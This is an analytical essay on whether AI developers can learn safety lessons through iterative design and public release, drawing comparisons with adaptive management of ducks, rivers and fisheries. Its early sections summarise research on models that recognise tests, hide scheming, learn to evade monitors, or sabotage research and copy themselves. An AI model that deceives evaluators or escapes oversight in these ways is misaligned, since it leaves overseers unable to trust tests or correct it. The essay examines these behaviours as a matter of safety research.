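The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if developers can see an AI's problems and keep revising the design, they can probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse. He concludes that the worlds where AI kills everyone are mostly ones where this process fails, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those. This is sound advice about where to put effort, but it doesn't show that the process is likely to fail. To argue that it is, Wentworth relies on particular ways it could fail.

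Wentworth mentions a sudden jump in ability and a model that deliberately deceives its testers, then describes failures that require neither. In one example, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the error messages on a dashboard. They remove the messages, so the software fails silently and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, has the same flaw. It corrects some problems at first, but it also favours mistakes that raters consistently overlook, even when the model isn't very capable.

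Another difficulty is knowing what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and shares the plans, without ever asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm.

Public release helps with part of this, because millions of users will ask questions that never occurred to the developer. But in the fusion example, someone discovers the bomb risk only after the plans are circulating.

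Max Harms, who has proposed training AI above all to accept correction, replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He asks whether a very careful team could start with a fairly powerful, mostly obedient AI and gradually make it fully "corrigible", meaning that it reliably lets people correct it or shut it down. He thinks the team would probably fail but isn't certain to. In a rough calculation that he describes as thinking aloud, he gives a 25% chance that a jump in ability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal does:

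0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11% chance of success

The multiplication assumes that the three dangers are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance of success with the same figures could be as high as 30%. Harms also imagines triple-checked training data, experts examining the model's internal workings and a single wise person in charge. His estimate therefore gives some hope for trial and error in a laboratory, but very little support for learning from a public launch.

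Wentworth answered that people who can't measure what they care about usually measure something related, and misunderstand how the two are connected. He thinks market feedback prevents this in some fields, if enough customers can recognise a bad product. By that reasoning, developers should learn a lot from public use about broken code or wrong medicine doses, and much less about faults that users can't see.

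To test Wentworth's worry about hidden problems, developers could train a model only against faults that ordinary raters notice, while independent experts track planted faults that raters usually miss. If both kinds of fault became less common together, and this held in larger models, his dashboard analogy would look much weaker.

### When the visible failures vanish first

One of Barak's collaborators raised a related objection in the comments on his post. Both had worked on a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The paper studied "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend. The collaborator disputed Barak's view that failed alignment would produce visible harm in good time. As models become better at recognising tests and receive more safety training, the collaborator expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero by default,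 and warned that "it will seem like progress". Companies also have commercial reasons to train away the misbehaviour they see without finding its cause.

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop a form of deception, and the model then passes the tests for it. Beforehand, the developer thought the training was equally likely to remove the deception or merely hide it. The model would pass 95% of the time if the deception was removed and 80% of the time if it was hidden. After a pass, the probability that the training removed the deception is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, only slightly above the original 50%.

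There is evidence that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models' ability to distinguish tests from real use grew with size along a predictable curve. This ability alone doesn't make a model behave differently.

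*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a case closer to the objection. An Anthropic model almost never misbehaved in evaluations, but it misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

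The remedies may not carry over from small models to large ones either. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that smaller models recognised tests mainly by the format of the prompt, whereas larger ones often reasoned from its content. If a developer learned on a small model to disguise tests by changing their layout, a larger model could still recognise them. Cleaning up the prompts and altering the models' internal activity together changed the behaviour in about 71% of cases on average, more than either method alone. This is a clear but modest example of a lesson that doesn't transfer, because all the models in the study were small by current standards.

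On the other side, in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research found higher rates of scheming in more capable models, with large differences between tasks. This fits Barak's expectation that failures will grow and can be studied. But Apollo Research also found much less scheming in the released version of Anthropic's Opus 4 than in an earlier version. The lower score could mean that training removed the tendency or that it made the tendency harder to see.

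This objection also gives OpenAI an argument for public deployment. If a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, its behaviour in ordinary use may be more reliable evidence. That advantage lasts only while the developer uses the evidence to measure the model. If the developer trains the model against every failure its monitors catch, the model may learn to avoid the monitors. In one Google training run, an accidental penalty similarly made a model less open about its shortcuts. The objection would look wrong if misbehaviour stayed low when researchers suppressed a model's recognition of tests, and if careful audits of real use found equally little.

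### Before or after the public launch

Everyone in these disputes wants to learn from weaker models before stronger ones arrive, but they disagree about who should use the weaker ones. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that testing just before launch suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their customers, but that a powerful AI can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, and AI agents working on the company's research may sabotage that research or copy themselves elsewhere. Even if the company stops using the model internally, the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist.

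METR therefore wants companies to forecast dangerous abilities, test for them before widespread internal use, protect the weights, monitor staff and AI agents, and tell the public more about unreleased models. It still thinks testing before launch is probably necessary. If METR is right, companies learn from a model's public use only after taking some of the most serious risks with that model. The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, which supports METR's view that danger can begin before release. Its argument would be weaker if independent inspectors with full access found that internal use had caused very few serious incidents over several generations of powerful models.

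*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a note by a member of the AI Futures Project, starts from a similar worry but argues against holding models back from the public. Companies use their newest AI to develop its successor, so the goals of a future AI that could seize power depend largely on the model that helped build it. By the time that successor is ready for launch, it may be too late to stop it, because it may appear safe and competition may make delay very difficult. Holding models back also widens the gap between the AI a company has and what everyone else knows about it, and keeps the best tools from outside safety researchers.

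The author's main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which staff began using on 24 February 2026 and which was still not public four months later. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because models at that level did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The author advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Barak agrees that a future with a single leading developer that deploys its models only internally would be risky, but he expects several companies to release models frequently.

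Many of the benefits in the note concern the spread of power and society's time to adapt, and would exist even if the developer learned nothing. The note's claim about learning is that full public use reveals a model's true capabilities. In a footnote, the author guesses that release to a limited group of outside partners misses most of the benefits of a public launch, but gives no data. OpenAI's paused long-running model is a counterexample for one kind of failure, since a small group of staff found problems that the tests had missed. Developers could check the guess by recording which dangerous abilities and failures partners find in a model, then counting how many more turn up after public release. If partners had already found nearly all the serious ones, the guess would be wrong about safety learning.

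One objection to public release is that it also equips people who want to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. According to the author, delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces this danger in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because wide use helps people understand the risks and gives more defenders access to the tools. In the longer term, the author thinks delay is probably harmful, especially if the worst weapons come from technologies that future superintelligent AI invents, because safety would then depend on how well society had handled AI as a whole.

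The paper also considers keeping public models permanently behind the best internal ones, so that defenders always have an advantage. This might be the best protection against misuse for some years, but it would be expensive and require discipline, and society might be unprepared if public models later improved suddenly. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology than in computer security.

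This reply is reasonable for a model whose misuse would do limited damage. It is much weaker if the first misuse could kill many people, because the author concedes the short-term danger and weighs it against long-term benefits that nobody has measured. If a public launch enabled an attack using an ability that defenders could have countered with a few more months of private access, that would be strong evidence against the advice.

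The author thinks faster AI research may be the biggest drawback of public release, since rivals can use a released model to speed up their own work. The author is not arguing for moving quickly in general, and in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

The author wants companies to release any model that can nearly or fully automate AI research to the public before using it for their own research. Barak's co-author had raised the same stage as a problem for OpenAI, whose safety rules call for a halt to further development when a model can fully automate AI research, until the company has specified safeguards. The co-author doubted that anyone could still risk looking for failures by releasing a model just short of that point.

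## Reviews of adaptive management: how often it was carried out

Even if lessons carry over from one AI model to the next, a developer still has to collect them and act on them. Researchers who reviewed adaptive management in fisheries, rivers and wildlife found many plans but very few experiments.

### Counting the attempts

*Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reviews 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts, all of which Walters had joined over 20 years. The exercises began with a computer model of the ecosystem, which participants used to find gaps in their knowledge that field experiments could fill.

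Seven of the 25 exercises led to relatively large experiments, and Walters considered only two of these well planned, with adequate controls and replication. In two other exercises, the participants could not think of a practical experiment. Of the remaining 16, some had ended without a visible product, and in the others the models were still being refined, with no end in sight.

Ten years later, Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, reported more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. He called most of them failures because they never carried out an experimental programme. The few that did had serious monitoring problems. He traced most of the failures to three institutional causes: agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling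 to admit uncertainty, and nobody was willing to do all the hard work of planning and leading a complicated new programme.

Allen and Gunderson (2011), in *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management*, also concluded that implementation had "failed more often than not". They described nine "pathologies and challenges" that can lead to failure, and thought the approach suited only some problems.

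Walters chose cases he knew first-hand, whereas Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature. In October 2011, they found 1,336 articles on ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation that mentioned adaptive management, and they read the 316 that emphasised it most. Only 61 articles, fewer than 5% of the 1,336, claimed to describe adaptive management in practice. These articles covered 54 separate projects.

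Half of the projects, 27, had quantitative results, but researchers compared those results with an underlying model of the system in only 13. (The abstract instead describes these 13 as the projects with published monitoring data.) All 13 did some monitoring, nine of them at regular intervals, but fewer than half both monitored regularly and changed their practice in response to the results. Most had lasted ten years or less, only three dealt with truly large-scale problems, and few claimed to be active adaptive management.

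The 13 include some successes. In New Zealand, for example, researchers learned useful things about reintroducing the hihi, a native bird, although their first attempt failed.

Rist and colleagues examined 2009 in more detail. Of 187 papers that mentioned adaptive management, only 15 (8%) reported doing it. More than half (56%) recommended it, but none of those assessed whether it was feasible in the case at hand. Another 29% used the term in the abstract, conclusion or keywords without explaining it or clearly connecting it to the research. One paper used the term only in its title.

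Rist and colleagues then checked those 15 papers against eight components of the original idea and found fewer than five per paper on average. Twelve papers included monitoring and 13 included reflecting on the results, but only eight included repeating the cycle. A manager who doesn't repeat the cycle may learn something but have no later decision to apply it to.

Nine of the 15 papers reported success, one reported failure, and five gave no verdict. Only three of the nine reported progress towards management objectives, and one of those was a modelling study with no fieldwork. For the other six, success meant informative assessment or monitoring, which is compatible with nominal learning. None of the 15 compared its results with what another approach would have achieved.

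Johnson and Pine judge that most programmes achieve single-loop learning at best, adjusting their actions but not their goals. They give no count, but their judgement fits the small number of projects that completed even that loop.

### How far to trust the counts

The figure of under 5% is a share of articles, not a success rate. Many of those articles were about theory, statistics or policy, so there was no project to report. The 25 exercises that Walters joined better show how often a plan becomes an experiment, because all of them began as plans. Of these, 28% reached the field on a large scale, and 8% did so with a sound design.

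Definitions also affect the totals. Walters uses "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms, so he would count a programme that learned a lot without an experiment as a failure. Yet the officials who set US duck-hunting rules learn mostly by comparing rival models with each year's monitoring data, and Westgate and colleagues say this system has greatly improved management. A looser definition would raise the count, but it would also let in some doubtful cases. Westgate and colleagues found two groups of agricultural researchers who used the term for adjusting fertiliser as measurements came in, a usage so broad that it would also cover simple feedback control.

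Published papers are a biased sample, which can make adaptive management look either rarer or more common than it was. Agencies often describe their work in reports that never appear in a journal, so a journal search will miss some real projects. Westgate and colleagues found no fisheries project that claimed to practise adaptive management, even though much of the early work was on fisheries. In 1997, Walters had described a large experiment on the effects of fishing as under way on the Great Barrier Reef. Westgate and colleagues suspect that the missing fisheries studies are in unpublished or hard-to-find reports.

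However, researchers rarely publish studies they had to abandon or explain in detail why they stopped. Another 58 of the 316 articles described projects that were just starting, almost as many as described projects in progress or complete. This could mean that adaptive management was growing quickly in 2011, or that most projects never get past the planning stage. The articles about new projects were 4.8 years old on average, so many of the projects were fairly recent, but some had had enough time to produce results.

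Authors also judge their own work. Walters spent decades promoting large experiments, and he mostly blames agencies and rival researchers for their absence. He may be right, since he saw events firsthand, but a manager who turned down one of his experiments might give a different explanation. In the 2009 papers, the people who ran the nine successful projects were also the ones who judged them successful.

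The most important limitation is that most of the failures Walters counted never got as far as an experiment, so they provide very little evidence about whether managers learn when they do run one. Rist and colleagues similarly argue that cost, institutional barriers and difficult stakeholders can hinder any kind of management, and that perhaps only one of the nine pathologies, the difficulty of experiments, is specific to adaptive management. They also point out that none of the 15 application papers reported costs or stakeholders as an obstacle.

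That last observation is weaker than it looks, because projects stopped by cost or conflict would seldom have produced an application paper. But Rist and colleagues are right that the reviews don't show that adaptive management performs worse than the alternatives. The reviews do show that organisations find it hard to turn a plan into a test, and then to change a decision because of the test. If a method works only in institutions that rarely exist, that is a serious practical limitation, even if its logic is sound.

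An AI company is unlikely to stall where most of these projects did, because it earns money from a release and will nearly always go ahead. But the release could lack everything that would make it a test.

### Why monitoring did not change decisions

In *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers on wildlife to measure which obstacles are most common. They counted each mention of an obstacle, separating those with empirical support from those that only cited earlier literature. Of the mentions with empirical support, 73% concerned the process of adaptive management itself, such as vague objectives, too few staff or poor monitoring. Another 14% concerned laws and institutions, and 13% concerned the ecosystem, including gaps in basic knowledge and events such as wildfires that disrupt an experiment.

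These are shares of mentions, not of programmes that failed. The choice of categories may also have influenced the result. Månsson and colleagues put 11 of their 16 subcategories under process, so mentions spread evenly across the subcategories would have given process 69%. They also counted poor leadership and fear of bad publicity as process obstacles, but Walters would probably call these institutional problems. The safest conclusion is that researchers report many more obstacles in how people organise the work than in the ecosystem itself.

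Problems with adaptive management often start before data collection, because nobody writes down the rival explanations that the data should distinguish. Johnson and Pine describe a restoration programme that is called adaptive but has no alternative hypotheses, too little money for monitoring and no rule for what will change if the results are unexpected. Years later, the programme has "data but no learning". Of the 15 application papers from 2009, only eight identified uncertainties and alternative hypotheses.

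The collapse of lake trout in the Great Lakes shows why it helps to write down competing explanations. Walters notes that fishing and the number of sea lampreys, which prey on the trout, both rose sharply at about the same time. Either could explain much of the decline, and more counts of trout won't separate the two explanations unless fishing and lampreys change at different times. A manager who hasn't written down both explanations may miss this and go on counting trout for years.

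In seven of the exercises Walters joined, agencies recognised the gaps in their knowledge but tried to fill them with better models instead of experiments. At one workshop, an agency representative called the participants' work "toy models" that should eventually give way to "real models". Walters objects that several models can fit the historical record equally well and still make very different predictions about a new policy. Adding detail may not help, because each added number is usually estimated from less data. Models of fish populations also multiply survival rates together, from egg to fry to young fish, so if one rate is twice what it should be, the forecast doubles.

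Walters and a colleague used a model to examine why sturgeon in the Kootenai River had stopped producing enough young after a dam was built. A loss of backwater habitat should have caused the failure many years earlier than it occurred, and a loss of nutrients several years later. The timing fit a reduction in summer flows. An agency can therefore use modelling to avoid testing explanations that the record already contradicts, but not to choose between explanations that fit the record equally well.

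Walters thinks self-interest helps keep the modelling going. Scientists can nearly always argue that the process they study needs more funding, and officials who want to put off a hard decision can agree with them. He is partly accusing his competitors for research money, but self-interest would explain why some projects kept refining their models indefinitely.

When monitoring begins, it may measure things that are irrelevant to any decision. A fisheries conference talk, *Putting the M&E Back into Adaptive ManageM&Ent* (M&E stands for monitoring and evaluation), listed as a common misconception the idea that existing monitoring is enough to judge whether an action worked. An agency may have counted fish at the same places for decades for reasons unrelated to its new policy, and have no comparison group to show whether a closure helped.

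According to Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, the law required an adaptive approach to evaluating California's marine reserves, and many people took part in deciding their size and location. But there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to show which reserves, if any, were doing any good, and public involvement did not provide that evidence.

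Good monitoring is also expensive. An experiment needs several sites for each treatment, and an agency that manages a whole ecosystem has to track far more than the number of fish. Walters found that managers generally preferred to cut treatments or shorten the experiment rather than try cheaper ways of collecting data, such as paying trained sport divers to count reef fish. These cuts save money, but they remove the comparisons and time needed for informative results.

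Delay further weakens the case for funding. Fish and other vertebrates may take a decade or two to respond fully, so most of the benefit goes to the next generation of managers. At a discount rate of 3% a year, information that will be worth $100 in 20 years is worth about $55 today. Walters replies that it would be unethical to ignore future users, and that people often overestimate the cost of an experiment by comparing it with a status quo that may not last.

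His best example concerns nuclear power stations on the Hudson River, which draw in and kill fish larvae. The stations could shut down for refuelling at the same time, so that researchers could compare years with and without the outages. This would cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost up to $1 billion. If there were a 10% chance that the authorities would order the towers, refusing the experiment would have an expected cost of $100 million. The calculation assumes that the experiment would show the towers to be unnecessary, which nobody could know beforehand. Rist and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has compared the costs of adaptive and conventional management within the same system.

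Even if the money lasts, someone has to admit it when the results show that the policy isn't working. Agency staff commonly told Walters that they had to present their options with certainty to stay credible with politicians. Teams estimating fish stocks routinely expressed more confidence than their data justified, because they expected the fishing industry to seize on the highest number in any wide range. Johnson and Pine likewise warn against evaluation systems that penalise managers for acknowledging that an earlier decision was not the best one.

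In this situation, an official can rationally do nothing, even if that is bad for the fishery. Changing policy brings immediate complaints from the people who lose by it, and embarrassment if it fails. Waiting brings fewer complaints, the problem may go away by itself, and even a short delay may leave the decision to a successor. Better evidence will not necessarily persuade an official with these incentives. The support for this explanation comes mostly from the experience of people who worked with agencies, and Walters concedes that few officials had admitted uncertainty openly enough for anyone to know how politicians would react.

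Finally, the people who understand the project leave. Månsson and colleagues found reports of high staff turnover that reduced agencies' abilities and interrupted their work. Westgate and colleagues describe how losing a project's champion can erode the partnerships that keep it going. If a champion has a 15% chance of leaving each year, they have about a 20% chance of still being there after ten years. If nobody wrote down the original hypotheses, their successor may not know what the measurements were for.

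Each of these causes suggests a question to ask about AI developers. The reviews can't answer them, because none of them looked at AI.

| Cause in ecosystem management | Corresponding question about AI |
|---|---|
| Nobody writes down rival hypotheses | Before a release, does the developer record competing explanations of a failure that real use could tell apart? |
| Modelling replaces testing | Does the developer rely on simulations and pre-release evaluations where it could compare safeguards in use? |
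| Indicators have no bearing on a choice | Is there any level of reported misuse that would lead the developer to make a different decision? |
| Funding for monitoring runs short | Does the developer keep paying people to review conversations after the launch, when the next model needs their time? |
| Managers pay a price for admitting doubt | Can the person who approved a release say that it was a mistake without damaging their career? |
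| Staff leave | When the engineers who built a safeguard move on, does anyone know what failure it was for and check that the next model still has it? |

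## Case studies of adaptive management: ducks, rivers and forests

The best-known success of adaptive management is the system for setting duck-hunting rules in the United States. It avoids most of the failures just described because scientists write down rival explanations in advance, score them against a large annual survey, and use a formula to turn the scores into advice for the next season.

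Nichols, Kendall and Boomer (2019), in *Accumulating evidence in ecology*, trace the system back to arguments in the 1960s and early 1970s over whether limits on shooting mallards should be strict or very loose. Biologists analysed the data repeatedly over the following decades, but their results on how hunting affected the population remained ambiguous. In 1995 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which regulates the hunting of migratory birds, went ahead without a clear answer and adopted a programme called adaptive harvest management. Fred Johnson, a scientist at the agency, led the programme, which began with the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent.

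### Four models of the mallard

One dispute was about survival. If hunting deaths are additive, every duck that a hunter shoots is an extra death. If they are compensatory, fewer ducks die of other causes when hunters shoot some, so moderate hunting leaves overall survival unchanged. Koons, Riecke and colleagues (2022), in *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management*, give the formulas, in which S is annual survival, S₀ is survival without hunting and K is the share of ducks that hunters kill:

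Additive: S = S₀(1 − K)

Compensatory: S = S₀ if K is at most 1 − S₀, and S = 1 − K if it is higher

Suppose 70% of ducks would survive a year without hunting, and hunters kill 12%. Survival falls to about 62% under the additive formula but stays at 70% under the compensatory one.

The other dispute was about reproduction. Mallards breed less successfully when there are more of them, an effect known as density dependence, but biologists did not know how strong it was. In the two reproduction models, R is the reproductive rate, N is the number of mallards and W is the number of ponds, both in millions:

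Strong density dependence: R = 1.139 + 0.138W − 0.113N

Weak density dependence: R = 0.717 + 0.108W − 0.037N

With 4 million ponds and 10 million mallards, the strong model gives a rate of 0.56 and the weak model gives 0.78. With 7 million mallards, the rates are 0.90 and 0.89, so a count from such a year gives almost no help in choosing between the models. Walters's fisheries manager had the same problem when two models agreed about the option that looked best.

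Combining two hypotheses about survival with two about reproduction gives four models. *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests* (Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky, 2002) explains that hunting should be most cautious if mortality is additive and density dependence is weak, and least cautious if mortality is compensatory and density dependence is strong. Learning which model is right could therefore change the hunting rules, provided that managers can use the survey to distinguish the models.

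### How one count changes the weights

Each model has a weight, which is the probability that it is the best of the four. In 1995 all four weights were 0.25. Every year, scientists use each model to predict the next spring's population, survey crews count the ducks, and the scientists update the weights with Bayes' theorem:

New weight = (old weight × likelihood of the count under that model) ÷ (sum of the same product for all four models)

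Suppose the likelihood of the observed count is 0.4 under the first model, 0.2 under the second and third, and 0.1 under the fourth. Multiplying each likelihood by the model's old weight of 0.25 gives 0.100, 0.050, 0.050 and 0.025, which add up to 0.225. Dividing each product by that total gives new weights of about 0.44, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11. A second year with the same likelihoods would change them to about 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The scientists then calculate the best hunting rules for every combination of ducks and ponds, giving each model influence in proportion to its weight.

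The real weights changed much faster at first. The table sums them by hypothesis, using figures from Johnson and colleagues for the years to 2000, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service for 2003, and Koons and colleagues for 2019.

| Year | Additive mortality | Weak density dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 1996 | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 2000 | Almost 100% | 8% |
| 2003 | 58% | 91% |
| 2019 | 72% | Almost 100% |

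In 2000 the weights implied 92% confidence that density dependence was strong. Three years later they implied 91% confidence that it was weak. Changes in method probably explain more of this reversal than new counts do. Johnson and colleagues had warned that the early weights moved so quickly partly because the calculation left out some sources of error. In 2002 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service corrected an 11% bias in the models' estimates of mallard population growth and revised the updating procedure to include all sources of prediction error. According to Koons and colleagues, the Service applied the bias corrections back to 1995.

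### Whether the learning changed the hunting

By 2007 the weights favoured additive mortality and weak density dependence, the most cautious of the four combinations. Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, reports that this led to a more conservative policy than in the programme's early years. The policy is a table of rules for every possible number of ducks and ponds, so a more conservative policy did not necessarily mean a shorter hunting season.

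Mallard seasons have stayed in the "liberal" category, the loosest available, for more than 25 years. In *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service identified the liberal option as the best choice for 2025 in all four flyways, the migration routes that serve as administrative regions. It described the restrictive, moderate and liberal options as essentially unchanged since 1997. Outdoor News (2025) reported that the 2026–27 season would also be liberal. The mallard population then fell by 11% to 5.9 million in 2026, its lowest level in over 30 years, according to a statement from the conservation group Ducks Unlimited carried by HuntingLife. In its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, Ducks Unlimited still expects the agency to recommend liberal seasons for 2027–28.

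This may mean that the population never fell far enough to require a stricter season under the more cautious table. Ducks Unlimited's panellists attributed yearly changes in duck numbers mainly to water on the prairies, and much less to hunting.

Learning was also worth less than the programme's founders had expected. Johnson and colleagues estimated that knowing the right model would be worth about 90,000 extra mallards a year if managers could control the harvest perfectly and wanted only to maximise it. Under the actual objective and hunting options, it was worth about 20,000, or roughly 1% of the expected harvest, which surprised the researchers.

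That small average comes entirely from one of the four models. Under the other three, managers who never learned anything would have got the same harvest as managers who knew the truth. If mortality was additive and density dependence weak, managers who never learned would have got 1.32 million birds a year instead of 1.42 million. The weights later favoured this model, so the knowledge may have been worth more than the average suggests, provided that managers acted on it.

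They had also limited how far they would act. In 2003, at the request of the Flyway Councils, which represent the states, the agency agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. In 2008 it redefined this population to exclude Alaska and at first lowered the threshold to 5.25 million. Simulations suggested that this would make closed seasons 70% more frequent in two flyways, so the agency settled on 4.75 million, which kept the expected results about the same as before. Its original assessment had found that closures above the threshold did not seem necessary for sustainable hunting. The limit may therefore have been harmless, but the agency had decided in advance that some findings could not close a season.

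The programme is also passive, since managers don't choose hunting seasons in order to learn from them. Johnson and colleagues calculated that an active strategy would change the harvest rate by less than one percentage point on average, so it would probably have added little under these constraints. They also noted that managers typically found it unacceptable to lose hunting to an experiment.

The rules for other ducks do change. Scaup had a restrictive season in both 2024 and 2025, and the limit on pintails tripled. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2023) recommended a limit of one pintail a day for 2024, after a count of 2.22 million. The next year's count was lower, at 1.97 million, but the Service recommended three a day for 2025 because it had adopted a new population model. New analysis clearly changed what hunters may do in this case, although it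 will take years of counts to find out whether the change was wise. There is little sign that the programme's new decision rule for mallards led to different decisions.

### The forecast that nothing will change

It is also unclear how much anyone learned about mallards from the shifting weights. A weight measures only how well a model predicts compared with the other models. Suppose one model always predicts 6 million ducks and another 5 million, while survey crews count 8 million every year. The first model's weight will approach 100%, even though its prediction is 2 million too low each time.

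Koons and colleagues, who include a biologist from the agency, therefore compared the mallard models with a null model, meaning one that leaves out the mechanism under test. Theirs predicts that next year's population will equal this year's:

N(t + 1) = N(t)

Meteorologists use a similar benchmark when they require a forecast to beat the guess that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. From 1996 to 2019, the null model's typical error was as small as that of the most heavily weighted mallard model. Its bias, the tendency to miss in the same direction, was less than a sixth of that model's and an eighth of that of the weighted average of all four models. The mallard models consistently predicted too few ducks. A second null model, which also included the number of ponds, had even less bias.

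This does not show that hunting has no effect on mallards. Koons and colleagues point out that a model can predict worse than a null model because its mechanism is badly specified, there are too few data or it omits something important. For instance, none of the four models allowed natural survival to depend on crowding, which may have created false support for additive mortality. Predicting no change also works well for a population that rarely changes much in a year, and decades of liberal seasons gave scientists little variation in hunting to learn from. Managers also could not use the null model to set a season, since it contains no hunting.

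But the result undermines the idea that one model's rise to a weight of 72% was itself evidence of learning. Koons and colleagues propose that managers look for new models whenever the existing ones fail to beat the null model. AI developers could use the same test. If a company claims that monitoring one model taught it to predict how often the next will fail, the company's predictions should at least be more accurate than assuming the failure rate will stay the same.

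The agency has since dropped the four mallard models, so it no longer has four weights to update. Its 2024 report uses a single integrated population model, which combines several kinds of data to estimate how much hunting reduces survival and how much crowding reduces breeding. The agency calls the new model's results reliable, but a comparison with the null model would be better evidence of that.

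### Learning about the goal

The yearly update of the weights is single-loop learning, because it adjusts the hunting rules towards a fixed goal. Johnson and Pine say double-loop learning began when managers recognised that hunters valued taking part and enjoying the hunt, and that the largest sustainable harvest was a poor proxy for this. In *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015) likewise conclude that managers need to study how society values waterfowl and how those values change. They credit the programme with reducing long-standing conflict over the rules, which is a benefit even if the seasons would have been the same without the programme.

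Recognising the problem has not yet changed the main goal, which in the report for the 2025 season was still to maximise the long-term harvest of mid-continent mallards. The Atlantic Flyway has gone further and since 2018 has based its general duck season on four other kinds of duck. But the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2022* (2022) records that the flyway postponed its first double-loop review by two years to collect enough data.

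Johnson and Pine add a third level, in which people redesign the institutions. A 2012 revision of the North American waterfowl plan called for managers to integrate hunting rules and habitat protection, which are controlled by different authorities. Managers have set up working groups, but no fundamental restructuring has followed.

In August 2026, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* replaced yearly federal rulemaking with a memorandum issued every three years. The agency says it will still decide harvest levels every year and will update the memorandum early if its decision frameworks require it. The Wisconsin Waterfowl Association's *WWA Town Hall Meeting Recap* claims that the agency is withdrawing from adaptive harvest management for lack of resources. That is one hunting group's account, and the new rule commits the agency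 to continued monitoring. But an agency could keep counting ducks while putting less effort into the models that make the counts useful.

### Floods below Glen Canyon Dam

Managers on the Colorado River ran large experiments, which duck managers were unwilling to do. Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, traps sand that once built beaches and sandbars in the Grand Canyon. To test whether an artificial flood could rebuild them, managers released about 45,000 cubic feet of water per second for a week in spring 1996.

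The flood built up sandbars, but surveys showed that much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, and the new deposits soon eroded. Managers had expected sand from tributaries to accumulate on the riverbed for years, but the river carried most of it away much sooner. They therefore timed later floods to follow large deliveries of sand. In 2012 the Department of the Interior adopted a protocol under which officials consider a flood based on measurements of incoming sand, and five floods took place between then and 2018. In this case managers noticed a problem, found its cause and changed their decisions for several later floods.

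The protocol resembles a decision trigger, but it does not require anyone to act. In autumn 2021 the river had enough sand for a flood, but officials declined to run one because the reservoir, Lake Powell, was so low. The next flood came in April 2023.

Managers had more trouble learning about fish. From 2003 to 2006, crews removed non-native trout from a stretch of river that is important to the humpback chub, a protected native fish. Chub numbers rose, but drought had lowered the reservoir and warmed the river over the same period, and warmer water also helps chub. Trout declined outside the removal area too, so biologists could not tell how much of the recovery the removals had caused.

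The falling reservoir later created a problem that the flood experiments had not addressed. Smallmouth bass, which eat native fish, live in the warm upper layer of Lake Powell, and as the water level dropped, that layer came closer to the dam's intakes. In 2022 biologists found young bass below the dam, a sign that the fish were breeding there. In July 2024 the department approved releases of colder water to disrupt the breeding, and the dam's operators began them that month. The cold water bypasses the turbines, so each release reduces the electricity the dam generates. Most of what managers had learned over more than two decades about when to move sand did not help them control the bass.

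### Spring pulses on the Missouri River

On the Missouri, the question was whether a rise in the river each spring would prompt the endangered pallid sturgeon to spawn. From 2006 the Army Corps of Engineers released pulses of extra water from a dam in some springs, and biologists tracked tagged fish. They found that sturgeon could spawn without the pulses. In 2011 an independent science panel concluded that the pulses, as designed, were unnecessary to cue spawning, and the Corps later dropped them from its operating rules.

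That negative result was useful, but it did not explain why so few young sturgeon survived. In 2018 the recovery programme adopted a new adaptive management plan that moves from research to small tests in the river, and then to larger action if the evidence supports it. This sequence is closer to a staged release than anything in the duck programme. But sturgeon take many years to mature, so managers may wait a long time to learn whether a measure has restored the population.

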